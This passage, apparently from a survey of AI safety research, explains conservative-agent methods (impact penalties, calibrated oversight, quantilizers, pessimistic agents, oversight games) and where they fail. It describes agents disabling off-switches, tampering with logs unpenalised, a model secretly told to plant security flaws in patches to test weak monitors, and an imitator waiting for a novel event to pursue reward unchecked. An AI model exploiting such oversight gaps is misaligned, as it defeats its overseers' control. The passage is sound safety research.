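An action is in the forbidden set if at least one piece of advice would expose it. For a plagiarised essay, that advice could be which library books to compare it with. Saunders also considers a much broader set, which contains every action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appears. The overseer could draw its advice from random places in the agent's memory, or from all strings of text up to some length, but some of those strings might persuade the overseer that a safe action was forbidden.

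The agent may also avoid good actions because it is unsure whether they are forbidden. In Saunders's example, an agent that hasn't read the whole library can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. Suppose the overseer compares each essay with 10 of the library's 100,000 books. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the source of a copied essay, so it sets the penalty at 20,000. The Shakespeare essay is worth 1, but it has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally resembling 20 books the agent hasn't read. If it does, the overseer has about a 1 in 500 chance of noticing. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.002 × 20,000 = 2, so the agent expects a net value of −1 from writing it. The agent writes about the blog post instead, because that essay is worth only 0.3 but has almost no chance of resembling anything.

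Saunders would prefer to adjust the penalty to each action's own chance of discovery. An essay that resembled 20 books would then carry a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty for writing about Shakespeare falls to 0.1, so the agent chooses Shakespeare. Nobody knows these chances exactly, so he suggests using an estimate that is certain to be too low. This still deters known forbidden actions, but it removes only part of the excess caution.

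He also applies the idea to an agent that might disconnect its off-switch. The overseer shuts the agent down at a random moment, reads its memory, and imposes the penalty if the agent was planning to disconnect the switch or trying to hide information. This works if the agent starts out safe and readable, and if the overseer can detect any attempt to change that. The second assumption is a strong one because it requires *d* to be above zero for every harm that matters.

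### Penalising large changes

The other approaches rely on something that tends to accompany harm and is easier to measure. An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own options, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a version called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent some extra goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. A robot that breaks a machine in a factory has made many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever its designers really wanted.

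In a situation *s*, let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be the score the agent could get on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

*R(s, a)* − λ × Σ | *Qᵢ(s, a)* − *Qᵢ(s, ∅)* | / Σ *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

*R(s, a)* is the ordinary reward for the task, the sums run over the extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

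Suppose the network agent is choosing between blocking a range of addresses and wiping and rebuilding a server. The extra goals are to deliver mail, make a backup and reach the payroll database. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10, 8 and 6 on these goals, a total of 24. The table uses a λ of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments. It also includes two further actions for comparison. All figures except λ are invented.

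| Action | Task reward | Mail, backup, payroll | Total change | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the addresses | 0.8 | 10, 7.5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Wipe and rebuild the server | 1 | 4, 8, 1 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Tamper with the logs | 1 | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Replace the failing storage system | 1 | 14, 14, 10 | 14 | 0.61 |

Without the penalty, the agent would wipe the server, because that earns 1 and the block earns 0.8. With the penalty, it prefers the block, even though nobody has to tell it that people would miss their mail.

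Tampering with the logs incurs no penalty, because the agent could deliver mail, make a backup and reach the payroll database exactly as well as before. A fourth goal that depended on the logs would create a penalty, but the designers would have to think of that goal or happen to generate it at random. The new storage system, which would help everybody, gets a larger penalty than the wiped server.

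Turner and colleagues penalise increases in an agent's options as well as decreases because of cases in which the agent expects people to switch it off. Being switched off would leave the agent with no options, so hiding to keep them counts as an increase. If only decreases counted, hiding would not be penalised. They tested this in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal only by first disabling an off-switch. Agents using two methods that penalised only decreases disabled the switch, while the agent using the full version of attainable utility preservation left it alone and also passed the other four tests. The extra goals used by the full version were random, and in one analysis as few as five were enough.

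A simpler version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. With the researchers' settings, an extra goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now. If the agent does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty before scaling is 1 instead of 250. The full version avoids this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after each action. A harm that develops slowly therefore gets its proper penalty only if the agent predicts far enough ahead.

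Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested whether the method works outside tiny worlds. They used SafeLife, a game on a large grid where patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which were not part of its reward. They used a single extra goal, which came from a small neural network trained on random exploration.

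The penalty cut side effects to 28, 39, 63 and about 75 per cent of an ordinary agent's on the four tasks. The penalised agent earned more points than the ordinary one on two of the tasks, about the same on one and fewer on the other. So an impact penalty needn't reduce performance, at least for agents that are still far from playing perfectly. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments. Raising λ also made the agent more conservative, until it stopped moving altogether.

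Penalising every difference from the starting state protected the green patterns better than attainable utility preservation did on most tasks. But on the task where new cells kept appearing by themselves, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. The world was changing whatever the agent did, so the penalty depended little on its actions.

### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

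Designers who use an impact penalty have to choose λ, and the SafeLife results show what happens if they set it too high. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several weak overseers replace the extra goals. Each gives a score *qᵢ* to every action the agent proposes and to a cautious baseline action *a₀*, such as deferring to a person. The system takes the action with the highest value of

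*U(s, a)* − λ × Σ | *qᵢ(s, a)* − *qᵢ(s, a₀)* |

where *U* is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. Afterwards, somebody observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and the system updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so λ levels off when about one action in 20 is harmful.

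Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / *n*

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline is harmless, that every other action gets a different score from it from at least one overseer, and that someone observes the loss.

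The last assumption fails for a hidden harm. When nobody notices a harm, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ. If people notice only a quarter of harmful actions afterwards, the system can hold the recorded rate at 5 per cent while the true rate is 20 per cent. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the recorded loss average out over time, but an error in a consistent direction can raise the true rate by as much as the error itself. If a serious harm always goes unnoticed, the error is 1, the largest possible, and the guarantee no longer limits the true rate.

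The researchers tested the method on 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, at different levels of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The lowest-effort patch was always written honestly and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

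The last column of the table compares the method with a weighted coin toss, which decides for each bug whether to use the most thorough patch or the baseline. The odds are set to let through the same share of flawed patches as the method does.

| Target rate of harm | Flawed patches accepted | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by the weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
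| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration works well, since the share of flawed patches stays near or below the target. But the overseers seem to have contributed little. At best, the method beat the coin by 1.2 percentage points, or fewer than four bugs out of 300. With a 5 per cent target, it fixed seven more bugs than the baseline did and accepted 15 security flaws.

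Using the coin does require knowing in advance how often the thorough patches are flawed, whereas the method learns this as it runs. In another test, the researchers raised the chance of a secret instruction from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, the method then accepted 6.1 per cent flawed patches, while a scheme in which the overseers voted, with an adjustable threshold, accepted 18.2 per cent.

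The method also rejects many good actions. In a simpler version of the experiment, the most thorough patch was flawed about 30 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent target, the system blocked 78.7 per cent of the flawed patches, but it fell back on the baseline for 66.5 per cent of all bugs, so it must have done so for about 60 per cent of the bugs where the most thorough patch had no flaw.

Part of the reason may be that the formula penalises any difference from the baseline, including a better score. Suppose all ten overseers give the baseline 0.6, an excellent patch 0.9 and a subtly flawed patch 0.5. The formula deducts 3λ from the excellent patch's score but only λ from the flawed one's.

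In a text-adventure game with ethical choices, a 10 per cent target cut the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. In the case of the dam, for example, the system would become more cautious only after the dam had failed.

### Staying close to what people do

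An overseer who doesn't know which actions are harmful may still know of someone whose actions rarely cause harm. Jessica Taylor used this idea in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers", written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the agent looks for the most profitable plan, it may find one that no trader would ever try.

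A quantilizer starts from a base policy, a way of choosing actions that people already consider fairly safe, such as imitating a competent employee. It ranks the base policy's actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top fraction *q* (the top 1 per cent if *q* = 0.01), and picks one of those at random in proportion to how often the base policy would take it. It behaves like the base policy when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser as *q* approaches zero.

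No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. If *D(a)* is the base policy's probability of taking action *a*, and *c(a)* ≥ 0 is the harm the action does, then

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ Σ (*D(a)*/*q*) × *c(a)* = (base policy's expected harm) / *q*

With *q* = 0.01, the agent does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the employee would. If the employee causes an average of £50 of damage per decision, the agent's average is at most £5,000. If one in a million of the employee's decisions is catastrophic, at most one in 10,000 of the agent's is. But if one in 50 of the employee's decisions is catastrophic, the limit is 200 per cent, so it does not constrain how often the agent causes a catastrophe.

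The bound holds even if nobody can recognise the harm. It also holds if the ranking favours harmful actions, so it limits the harm an agent can do by selecting actions for their hidden effects. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top 1 per cent of the ranking.

But the designers must apply *q* to whole plans rather than to each step. If the agent picks from the top 1 per cent at each of three successive steps, it can make a harmful sequence 100³, or a million, times as likely.

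A quantilizer rarely takes actions that the base policy would hardly ever take, so it loses brilliant ideas along with disastrous ones. If the employee would think of Christiano's action X once in a million decisions, the agent takes it at most once in 10,000, even if everyone can see that X is best. Suppose the usefulness of the employee's possible actions follows a standard normal distribution. The average action in the top 1 per cent is worth about 2.7, while the best of a million is worth about 4.9. That difference would put a developer at a disadvantage against less cautious rivals.

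### When the trusted policy is an imitation

In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would do. Chatbot developers already do something similar to quantilizing. They start with a model trained on human text, train it further for reward, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the actions came from the new agent and not from the base policy. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence from its base policy of at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

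Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection is unreliable when the base policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to be uncertain about what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.

Suppose a trusted administrator would never turn off the logs. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can take an action at most 100 times as often as its base policy would, so if the administrator were the base policy, the quantilizer would never turn off the logs either. But if the base policy is a model of the administrator, it might give the action a probability of one in 1,000 during a new kind of attack. The quantilizer could then turn off the logs up to 10 per cent of the time.

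Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal predictor, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. One program is "act like the administrator". Another is "act like the administrator until the network first carries a million connections in an hour, and then do whatever earns the most reward". The two make identical predictions until that hour, so earlier data can't separate them, just as a record of checked successes can't separate a process that is reliable everywhere from one that is reliable only where checked. The second program is slightly longer, so it starts with less weight, but the ratio between the two weights stays the same until then.

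If the addition takes 20 bits to write, the second program has at least 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. An agent can then wait for the busy hour and pursue reward without limit, with a total divergence of about 20 bits over its life, so a limit higher than that doesn't rule out the plan.

More training data helps surprisingly little. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated new one, which takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

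The theorem describes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so the researchers also trained a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B, for reward while keeping it close to its original version. The original still gave some probability to simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment makes the argument more plausible for real systems, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in an agent with more dangerous options.

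They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no way to test an approximation.

### Preparing for the worst plausible theory

The agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter propose in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also asks for help. It keeps many theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects theories, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any selected theory predicts.

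Suppose an agent is considering a change to the network and has three theories about what the change will do.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9% | 2% |
| Third | 1% | 50% |

An agent that averages over the theories puts the chance of harm at 0.77 per cent. A pessimistic agent with a threshold of 95 per cent considers the first two theories and assumes a 2 per cent chance of harm. With a threshold of 99.5 per cent, it considers all three and assumes a 50 per cent chance.

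An agent this cautious would hardly try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor from time to time. The mentor can be a person or any policy that people already trust. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while handing over control less and less often. They also prove that if an event has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it unless the mentor does so first. The designers don't have to say which events worry them, although avoiding more complicated events requires more pessimism.

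This agent treats the lack of a precedent as the sign of danger, so it may refuse a harmless innovation for years until the mentor tries it. The rule also weakens whenever the mentor makes a mistake. If the mentor once deletes the backups by accident, deleting them is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem's protection no longer covers it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a related safeguard, a separate system that estimates how likely an action is to cause some specified harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. One version multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. This is meant to be more cautious than averaging over the theories. In the table, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the system uses the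 third theory's estimate of 50 per cent. An overseer who tolerates a 1 per cent risk would block the change on this estimate but approve it on the average. Bengio and colleagues show that with enough independent data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chosen theory's estimate.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this safeguard needs a definition of the harm, but it can approve an unprecedented action if every plausible theory predicts that the action is safe. Both results depend on the true theory being among the candidates. If no candidate predicts that the change will cut off a monitoring service, even the most pessimistic estimate leaves out that harm. Both results also describe ideal calculations that a real system could only approximate.

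### The nuclear reactor

A mentor who is safe alone may be less safe when the agent hands over control in the middle of a plan. Someone raised this objection to delegative reinforcement learning, a similar scheme in which the agent sometimes passes control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor which actions are safe. Suppose the agent is partway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The advisor would never have started building one, so their good record in ordinary situations is weak evidence of what they will do in the control room, where doing nothing might be the most dangerous choice.

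To judge which actions were catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world. The scheme would then require solving the problem of informed oversight, which it was supposed to avoid.

The scheme's defender suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. An agent that learned to behave like the advisor would have to keep one too, so whoever took over could read what it was doing. A sensible advisor also wouldn't start a reactor without seeing an explanation of how it worked, so neither would the agent. The critic answered that writing the plan in the diary was essentially the same as making the agent transparent. The defender agreed but thought the scheme had an advantage, because the transparency would come from the training and wouldn't need a separate technique.

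The diary would probably help if the agent is honest and a careful reader can follow its plan, but it has the same limits as any other explanation the agent writes. The scheme also rules out any plan the advisor wouldn't have begun, even if the reactor is safe.

### When the overseer sees only the danger

Sometimes an overseer can tell that an action is dangerous without knowing how to do the job. A passenger who can't drive can still shout when the car heads for a wall. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an overseer of this kind. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or step in. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asked.

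In their first experiment, an agent had learned to cross a grid by the quickest route. The researchers then put lava in three places along that route. The overseer could recognise lava but did not know where the agent was going, so when it stepped in, it replaced the agent's move with a random one that avoided the lava. Both players lost 50 points if the agent touched lava, 0.1 when the agent asked for help and 0.1 when the overseer stepped in. Ignoring any delay, asking for help was therefore worthwhile when the chance of touching lava was above 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent.

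After training, the agent reached its goal without touching any lava. It asked for help on about 28 per cent of its moves, mostly near the lava. Random corrections were enough because the agent could still reach the goal from wherever they left it. An overseer of the reactor couldn't rely on random corrections, since a random switch that looks harmless may make things worse.

The researchers also prove a limit on how much the corrections can reduce performance. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the agent's original plan, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the lava experiment γ was 0.99, so even a loss of 0.1 per correction would allow a total loss of 10, as much as the agent earned for reaching its goal.

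In a second experiment, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the overseer in office tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions were vague. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This shows that a model can learn when to ask, although no people took part and the researchers had labelled the risky steps in advance.

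Overman and Bayati also show that, under certain conditions, the agent can't gain by acting alone in a way that hurts the overseer. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the overseer the same reward, as in these experiments, but then the result is true almost by definition. An agent with a different goal could choose not to ask the overseer.

The training also depends on the overseer's list of dangers. The players lose 50 points for crossing anything on the list, so the agent avoids it even when crossing would be harmless, as with cooled lava. If a fourth patch of lava looked like ordinary dirt and wasn't on the list, the players would lose nothing for crossing it and would save 0.2 points each time by not asking and not intervening, so training would teach the agent to walk straight across.
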